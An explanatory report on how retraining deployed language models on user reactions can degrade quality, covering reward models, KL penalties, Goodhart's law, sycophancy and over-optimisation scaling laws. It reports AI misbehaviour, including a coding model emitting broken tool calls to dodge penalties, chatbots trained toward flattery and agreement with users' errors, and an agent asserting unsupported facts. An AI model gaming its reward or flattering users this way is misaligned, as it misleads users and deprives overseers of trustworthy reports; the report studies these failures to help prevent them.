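# Retraining AI models on user feedback: how quality drifts and how evaluation gates try to stop it

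## How a deployed model is retrained on its users' feedback

Developers keep changing large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, after releasing them. They first train a model to predict text and then, in a phase called post-training, adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. Post-training has relied heavily on paid annotators, who judge responses under written guidelines. A product with millions of users provides another source of judgments, because people give responses a thumbs-up, abandon the chat or ask for another try. The developer can log these reactions, retrain the model on them and release the result to the same users, in a repeating cycle called a feedback loop.

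Developers have decent reasons to retrain a deployed model on its users' feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators who follow a rulebook may not share the priorities of everyday users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, give a different reason for coding assistants in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They point out that it is far easier to simulate the computer that runs a model's commands than the person who supervises the model. Training on live use removes the need to simulate that person.

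### Once around the loop

The loop starts when the deployed model responds to users and the product records what they do next. Some reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart, a star rating or a written complaint. Others are implicit: the user does something for their own purposes, and the developer infers a judgment from it. Pressing "regenerate", for example, suggests dissatisfaction. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues track whether the model's edit persists in the user's codebase and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where one signal is whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a response.

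Raw logs are too large and too lopsided to train on directly. Nie and colleagues first filter them for privacy and safety, then remove near-duplicate prompts. They cap each character at 3% of the sample and ensure that at least 10% of the conversations are first turns. These rules determine whose reactions count and by how much.

The developer then turns the reactions into a reward, a number attached to each response, and updates the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Before release, the newly trained version, called the candidate, has to pass an evaluation gate, a set of checks with thresholds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for ChatGPT at that time: offline test sets for mathematics, coding and chat; hands-on sessions with in-house experts; safety evaluations; and finally a small A/B test. In an A/B test, the developer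 gives the candidate to some randomly chosen users and the deployed version to others, and compares how the two groups behave.

If the candidate passes, it becomes the deployed version, and users then react to its responses. Engineers call training data on-policy when the version being trained also produced the data. Old logs are less useful because they record reactions to responses that the current model may no longer give. Jackson and colleagues release often partly because they expect stale data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

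### From reactions to a reward

Users react to a tiny share of responses, but training needs a score for every response the model might produce. To supply these scores, the developer trains a second neural network, called a reward model, on human judgments or user reactions.

When the data consist of comparisons, the usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

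P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The developer trains the network to make the recorded choices probable by minimising the average loss across comparisons. The loss for each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 would pick A. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.37 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.17 and training moves them in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the prediction or the loss, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Two reward models trained on different months of data may also have different zero points, which matters when comparing versions over a year.

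Users give a thumb or heart to a single response, with no rejected alternative to compare it with. The developer can use these reactions to train a classifier that estimates the probability that a response will receive one. Han and colleagues did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They built a set of one million examples, raised the share of loved responses to 10%, and trained an 8-billion-parameter network to distinguish loved responses from the rest, given up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Raising the share inflates the classifier's estimates. If the examples were otherwise drawn at random, it multiplies the odds by about 111, so an output of 50% corresponds to a real chance of roughly 0.9%. It doesn't change the ranking of responses, which is mostly what retraining the chatbot uses.

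Nearly all good responses receive no heart reaction, so a missing heart is weak evidence about a response's quality. Nie and colleagues found that user signals were noisy even after heavy filtering. They used annotators' preferences as the main reward and predicted user reactions as an auxiliary one.

### Training against the reward

Reinforcement learning, in this setting, means that the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Left alone, the process would chase the reward wherever it led. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, often the model as it stood before this phase of training. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference. The objective is to maximise

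average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far π's output distribution has moved from that of π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

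For a fixed reward, the best attainable model has a simple form:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

In the earlier example, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. If the reference model gives each half of the time, the optimal model at β = 1 gives A 69% of the time, exactly the share of people who prefer it, and is 0.07 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B rises to e^8, or about 3,000 to 1. The model then gives A almost always, at a distance of 0.69 nats, although 31% of people still prefer B. A smaller β therefore makes the model favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly for the same difference in reward. The penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same for a shift toward accuracy as for an equally large shift toward flattery.

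Real systems mix several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted hearts. Their algorithm sampled four responses per prompt and trained on the best one, with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. Nie and colleagues also use a KL penalty in their final reinforcement-learning stage, but they measure divergence from a moving average of earlier checkpoints, so the reference changes during training.

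A retraining loop can also run without anyone specifying a reward. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a model of 4 billion parameters attempted planning problems, an automatic check selected the valid solutions, and the next generation trained on them. Within five generations, the number of solved problems more than doubled in every domain tested. Selecting outputs this way amounts to giving a reward of one to those kept and zero to those discarded. This is harmless in planning because a plan is either valid or invalid. The paper warns that when users select outputs by keeping and sharing them, the model trains on an implicit reward that is hard to control.

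### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers want responses that are correct, useful and safe, and that leave the person who asked better off. This report calls that target quality. No log records it, so developers optimise a measurable signal in its place, called a proxy. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy. One proxy can also stand in for another. The stated aim of the character-chat team at Meta is engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. Engagement stands in for whether the product serves people well, annotators' preferences stand in for engagement, and the reward model's score stands in for those preferences. Each of these measures can diverge from what it stands in for, independently of the others.

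Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is more useful for feedback loops because pressure comes in degrees, and a developer who trains lightly on a decent proxy may well get a better model.

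Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a measured score is the true quality plus random error, picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. When a developer compares twenty candidates by their thumbs-up rate and releases the top one, some of its lead comes from which users happened to rate it that week. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to correct, since a statistician can discount the score for the noise.

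In the extremal variant, optimisation drives the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a reward model may have learned from logs in which responses ranged from curt to friendly and the friendlier ones really were better. Training can then produce gushing responses that are rare in the logs, which the reward model still scores highly by extrapolation. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be abrupt, which makes it hard to predict from behaviour in the region where the relationship holds.

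Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer optimizes for something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be longer and people tend to rate them higher, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

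The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Users who know that thumbs feed the training could band together to vote down every answer on a topic they dislike, and Han and colleagues report that user feedback is occasionally adversarial. It is less clear whether the trained model can be that second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* defines the adversarial case as the model actively manipulating the proxy, and judged the models of its day too weak to do this. Cursor's coding model has since learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded any example with a broken tool call. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward through a flaw in how it is computed, and it can be described as causal Goodhart without assuming the model has any aims.

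### Loops in production

Companies already run such loops in large products, at very different speeds. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the year after May 2024. The last added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI rolled it back within days. Meta's character-chat model went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Those eight came five to eight weeks apart on average, depending on whether the series ended in April or September 2025; Nie and colleagues give both dates. Cursor releases a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours.

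The newest case comes from Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports six versions of a customer-service agent between late July and mid-October 2026, 7 to 25 days apart. Unlike the other loops, this one does not train on star ratings. The agent learns from failures that a separate inspection process has confirmed, and Jiang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on outcomes because they had no reward that tracks user satisfaction. They use ratings only in the live comparison before promoting a version. This puts less optimization pressure on the ratings than training on them would, though choosing versions by them still applies some.

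A short release cycle limits which checks a gate can include. Meta ran each A/B test for seven days, which is impossible in a five-hour cycle, so the decision on any single release of Composer has to rest largely on automatic test suites. Those suites are also proxies, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own offline evaluations. The developer sees a feedback score that rises from version to version and a list of checks that the candidate has passed. The developer still needs to know when a rising score stops indicating a better model, and whether the pre-release checks can detect this.

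## What user feedback measures and what it misses

Whether a rising feedback score means a better model depends first on what goes into the score. Write a user's reaction to a response as

reaction = quality + bias + noise.

Noise is error that differs from one user to the next and averages to zero, such as when one person is in a hurry or another hits the wrong icon. Bias is error that many users share, for example because they habitually thank the model at the end of a chat. Averaging n independent reactions shrinks the typical size of the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the bias unchanged, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of quality plus bias.

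Some noise remains even at the scale of a large product. When Han and colleagues tested their heart-trained chatbots on live users, each version answered at least a million prompts, and the baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million. The version with mild training on predicted hearts received 9.7% more, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. A hundred times as many prompts would narrow that to roughly 9% to 11%, but more prompts can't show whether the hearts went to the better responses. Both intervals treat prompts as independent, although one user may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

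Noisy labels can be good enough for training a model and still make poor test cases. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of character-chat responses, then trained reward models on different selections of the labels. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair matched the annotators' unanimous verdicts 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on pairs where all three agreed and 66.8% for an untrained baseline. When tested against single labels, however, the baseline scored 59.0% and the trained models between 58.9% and 60.2%, so training appeared to make almost no difference. These results apply only to random disagreement, because unanimous labels would still contain any bias the annotators shared, such as a taste for flattery.

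### Who reacts

The chance that a response receives a heart is the chance that the user reacts at all, multiplied by the chance that the reaction is a heart. A model can raise the chance of a reaction by producing the kind of message people react to, without answering any better. Han and colleagues found that hearts in the Meta AI chatbot were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. After the model was trained on predicted hearts, the heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

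Hearts record only approval, but in written replies, users try to get a better answer far more often than they give praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and added feedback or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, or about one message for every 21 attempts to get a better answer.

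After the fifth turn, these renewed attempts made up 83% of user messages. This is a problem for any signal that counts a continued conversation as a success, because the user may still be trying to get a usable answer. The problem is probably smaller in Meta's character chats, where people often talk for the sake of talking.

People who send heart reactions may also want something different from those who don't, so a small group could end up setting a chatbot's tone for everyone. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their histories, and judged that 84.5% wanted a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. The comparison is loose because the two products have different users and the WildChat preferences are inferred.

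### Four biases in Meta's character chats

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions and found biases that were easy to overlook and made the predictions unsuitable for direct optimisation. In a small study comparing model versions, the predictors for thumbs-up and continued conversation gave win rates similar to those from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

The first bias comes from delayed feedback. Users often don't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the concrete answer that follows. The predictor then scores the question low, even if it made the good answer possible. Training on that score pushes the model to guess what the user meant and answer at length. Training on hearts had a similar effect. Both heart-trained versions that Han and colleagues tested ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as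 the baseline.

Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where people exchange thanks and good wishes. Training on these labels therefore rewards a model for flattery and for sounding as if the chat is over, at any point in the conversation. In the training data behind the heart predictor, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's responses and in 2.8% of responses from the version trained most heavily on hearts, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's messages were unclear.

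The balance of positive and negative labels varies by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore reduce its error by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the response. If this shortcut adds the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, the score carries less information about the response, but the best attainable model doesn't change, because the factor e^(c(x)/β) cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The shortcut misdirects training only if a response can change the type of conversation the predictor recognises. The model being trained would then gain by drifting from a practical request toward role-play.

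Differences in thumbs-up rates between types of use can also mislead a developer who compares versions by their average rating. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of ratings for role-play and image responses, and 90% of the role-play ratings and 60% of the image ratings are thumbs-up, for an average of 75%. If a new version scores two percentage points lower in each category but gets 60% of its ratings from role-play, its average rises to 76%. Random assignment in an A/B test removes most of this problem, unless the new version changes what people use it for.

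Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the latest response. Users may give a thumbs-up to an ordinary reply because they have enjoyed the chat, or withhold one from a good reply because they are already annoyed. Within a single turn, the earlier mood is part of the prompt, so its effect cancels as before. But the model's earlier responses help set that mood, so training that rewards whole conversations would encourage the model to keep the user pleased from the start and put off unwelcome corrections.

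One experiment seems to suggest that labels on single responses are nearly as good as comparisons. Han and colleagues took pairs of responses that annotators had compared, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking responses than one trained on the full pairs. However, the labels came from comparing two responses to the same conversation, so they were mostly unaffected by the user's earlier mood, which confounds real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

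### Reactions to things outside the model's control

A customer whose dinner never arrived may give the support agent a low rating whatever the agent does. Meituan's food-delivery business does not use customer satisfaction in training, and its rules for inspecting conversations suggest a reason. Jiang and colleagues treat low satisfaction, a long conversation or a request for a human as a weak signal, which can justify suspicion but cannot establish that the agent failed. To establish a failure, an external frontier model must find evidence in the transcript, the order data and the policy in force, and an independent reviewer must confirm it.

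The next step is to find the cause of the failure, which may be a bad decision by the model, an error in the written procedure, a broken tool, or a server timeout. Only failures caused by the model enter its training data. Jiang and colleagues argue that treating every failure as the model's error can teach the model to compensate for defective components.

The argument applies especially to satisfaction. If a refund tool fails and the customer is angry, a satisfaction reward penalises the model regardless of what it wrote. The model could raise its rating by promising a refund that the tool never issued. Ratings can also be too high. In one of the paper's examples, the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared, when the order status was only "not picked up". A customer might be content with that reply, but the inspection rules count it as an error because the agent had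 no evidence for it.

Over five updates, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. User satisfaction also improved, even though the model wasn't trained on it, going from 4.6 percentage points below the commercial model it was replacing to 1.7 points above. No parallel version was trained on satisfaction, so the result can't show which reward works better. The measured failure rate also depends on the same inspection procedure that selects the training examples. Although the cases are separate, a type of error that the inspecting model overlooks would be missing from both the training examples and the failure rate.

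### The preference for agreement

Some of the bias in user feedback comes from people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Training on such preferences can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

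*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model built from human judgments. The paper's analysis assumes a reward model with unlimited capacity and unlimited comparisons, so there is no sampling noise. Even under these assumptions, the bias survives and training can magnify it.

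Suppose a user states something false. The reference model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and about 62% of raters prefer agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then scores 0.5 higher than correction, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/β). The trained model agrees 29% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.25, and 97% at β = 0.1, so a mild preference among raters can make the model agree almost every time. If 62% had preferred correction, training at β = 0.25 would have cut agreement to 3%.

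Counting how often raters prefer agreement is not always enough to predict whether training will raise or lower it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful, and 55% of raters prefer each of these to the correction. The tenth is blatant, and 99% prefer the correction. Agreeing responses now score 0.28 below the correction on average, because the strong preference against the blatant response outweighs the slight preference for the other nine. Very light training, at β = 10, lowers agreement slightly, from 20% to 19.7%. Heavier training, at β = 0.1, raises it to 63%, because the model has shifted toward the tactful responses and the blatant one no longer matters. A developer who checked only the lightly trained model would wrongly expect heavier training to lower agreement too.

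Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others.

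So the reward favored accuracy on most prompts, and training the model to maximize it would make the model better on those prompts and worse on a substantial minority. The 128 responses came from a model told to agree or to correct, and may differ from what it would write without those instructions. The reward models were public, so the experiment did not measure the thumbs or heart ratings that a product's users give.

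Users could well be more biased than annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer a response that agrees with it. They did not test this, but nearly all user feedback comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Han and colleagues' findings on heart reactions are at least consistent with the conjecture. Users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and a predictor trained on those reactions was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The predictor also sometimes penalised valid refusals, and an attempt to filter out the examples that caused this barely helped.

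### What training on user reactions has gained

The case for user feedback is that it comes from people doing real tasks, which is why Cursor trains on live use rather than on simulated users. In an A/B test there, Jackson and colleagues found that their coding model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both metrics measure the same kind of user reactions that supply the reward, so they can't independently confirm that the code was better. The company argues that a model has a harder time cheating real users than cheating a benchmark, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but whether it does is disputed. Users do reject a broken edit when it gets in their way, but they may keep code with a security flaw for months.

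Simulated users can also be useful for training. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents in eight environments where language models played the user, and the resulting skills carried over to real users in some evaluations.

Written feedback contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Jin and colleagues used it for training. When a WildChat user asked for something better, they had a model rewrite the earlier response to address the request, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also supplied a summary of the user's long-term preferences. In an automated judge's comparisons with ChatGPT's original responses, the Llama model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Ten human participants, who judged 50 responses each, preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

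User feedback added only about six points of this gain, since training on rewrites produced without it already reached 46.3%. The method also depended on a filter to remove bad prompts and rewrites. It gained 23.4 points on this evaluation with the filter and 2.5 without it. The experiment used old logs and replaced ChatGPT's responses with reconstructions by Llama, so users had complained about different text from the text used in training. The paper also reports that reasoning scores rose from 26.5% to 31.8% across four benchmarks, but the users in that experiment were simulated and pointed out known errors in mathematics solutions.

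Training on hearts is closer to what a product would do, and its side effects are easier to see. Hearts have some connection with whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that a first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, though happier users might both send hearts and return. Their predictor also predicted live heart rates with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier model versions, none of which had trained directly on hearts.

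Training on hearts raised the heart rate by 9.7% when the predictor had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3. Safety violations on a fixed set of prompts rose from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7%, respectively, and the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 and 1.28. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so the paper's description of these drops as losses of 4% and 16% means little. The larger drop, 0.25, implies that annotators would prefer the baseline to the 0.3 version in roughly 56% of comparisons. The 0.3 version received about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages than the baseline.

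## Why optimising a proxy stops improving quality

When Meta put a heavier weight on predicted hearts, its chatbot earned more hearts but became less helpful. Comparing two weights isn't enough to find the point where extra reward stopped improving quality, so researchers have studied the simpler case of a single round of training against a fixed reward model, raising the optimisation pressure step by step. Quality usually rises at first. Over-optimisation begins when quality stops improving while the reward model's score keeps rising.

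### Selection on a noisy score

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest kind of optimisation pressure to analyse. The model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the product returns the one with the highest score. Increasing n increases the pressure.

Let V be a response's quality and U = V + E its score, where the error E is independent of V and both follow a standard normal distribution. This is regressional Goodhart with equal variances, so on average half of any score is quality:

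average of V given U = u is u/2.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.55, while the quality of the response with that score averages about 1.77. A developer who treated the score as a direct measure of quality would therefore expect about twice the actual quality, on average.

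Selecting from more responses still improves quality on average. With 10,000 responses, the winning response has an average score of 5.45 and an average quality of 2.72. If quality (V) and error (E) have different variances, the fraction of the score that reflects quality changes from one half to Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). This fraction is still positive, so expected quality rises with the score. Normal, independent error can therefore explain why a model's quality falls short of its score, but not why quality would decline with more selection.

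The same holds for training with a KL penalty. The optimal model multiplies each response's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(E/β). Because quality V and error E are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of quality. Average quality reaches 1/β, as it would without the error. The error only increases the model's KL divergence from the reference model, from 1/(2β²) to 1/β² nats.

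### Errors that make quality stall or fall

The result changes if the reward model occasionally makes a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. Suppose training shifts a share c/t of the model's responses to ones that the reward model overrates by more than t. The average score then rises by about c or more, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (c/t) · ln((c/t)/q), where q is the share of the reference model's responses that are overrated by more than t.

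With c = 10 and a tail of q = 1/t³, the trained model at t = 1,000 gives a wildly over-scored response once in every 100 responses, at a KL distance of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it does so once in every 100,000 responses, at a distance of 0.0003 nats. In both cases the average score rises by at least 10 points, while nearly every response is as good or bad as before. The KL penalty is close to zero, so it doesn't stop the model from raising its score this way. If the errors were normally distributed, the distance would be about ct/2, or 5,000 nats at t = 1,000, and the penalty would be large enough to prevent it.

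Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but they don't expect ordinary training with a penalty to produce one. They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot, but on random text it was unclear whether they had a heavy tail. They then searched for text that the larger model would wrongly score highly. Giving the best string they found 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Some rewards, such as a predicted probability of a thumbs-up, can't have a heavy tail because they lie between 0 and 1. Heavy tails are a risk for future rewards, but they probably don't explain the declines seen so far.

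A more likely cause is error that depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues sketch an example in which the reward model is unreliable only on mediocre responses. Quality V is standard normal, and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward looks unbiased. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74. Those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because about 97% of them are mediocre responses with large positive errors. The paper gives zero as the limit under ever stricter selection, while a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. Either limit caps average quality, which would grow indefinitely without the error.

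Uneven errors are also likely in extremal Goodhart, where training moves the chatbot outside the range of responses the reward model learned from. A reward model can look accurate on ordinary pairs of responses and still fail to distinguish the best responses from those that merely resemble them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best responses, and that its average accuracy is a poor guide. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, found that as the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

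Quality can also fall when a response has limited room and the proxy gives the wrong weights to its contents. Suppose a response can contain warmth a and substance b, with a + b at most 1. Quality is a + 2b, but the reward model learned from users who overrate warmth, so it computes 2a + b. Training starts at a = b = 0.2 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Warmth | Substance | Proxy | Quality |
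|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reply is full | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

While the reply has room, warmth and substance both grow and quality more than doubles. Once the reply is full, the proxy can rise only by replacing substance with warmth. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this geometry is general. The behaviours available to an agent form a shape with flat sides, and rewards are linear functions on that shape. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees, training on the proxy from inside the shape improves both until it reaches a side. Training then moves along that side, and the true reward may start to fall.

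*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a decline in a model trained on medical questions using a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-windedness, inaccuracy and irrelevance. Misreading the rubric was not the main problem, because a strong model had applied it during training.

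### Measuring the turning point with a gold model

Measuring how quality changes as optimisation pressure increases would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a chatbot against each one. They used the gold model to score the chatbot's responses at every stage.

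The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

In nearly every run the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted was

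R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million responses. Few products would sample that many, but training can easily move a model that far.

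For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20 nats) and falls to zero at d ≈ 12.2 (148 nats). The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the chatbot and to make it worse, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

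The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The KL penalty, though popular, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was similar to stopping early. The paper warns that this finding may depend on the training settings.

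### Larger models and newer methods

The chatbots in that experiment had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. One newer approach, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Quality again rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence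 for any particular formula.

It's less clear whether larger chatbots over-optimise sooner. In the 2022 experiment, both sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding rests on only two sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained four sizes of model to write stories. The reward came from judges, which were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, and a 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the results. When the judge reasoned before choosing, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. The 4-billion model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion model around step 130. These results may not conflict with the 2022 finding, which compares models at equal KL divergence, because a larger model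 may move further from its starting point with each step.

The same experiment casts doubt on the usual practice of choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once, but the latter trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an off-the-shelf judge by the same step. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

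Larger reward models still help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the reward rose largely because responses got longer, while response length stayed much more stable with the largest.

More feedback helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in quality from M comparisons at a KL divergence of K nats:

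gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

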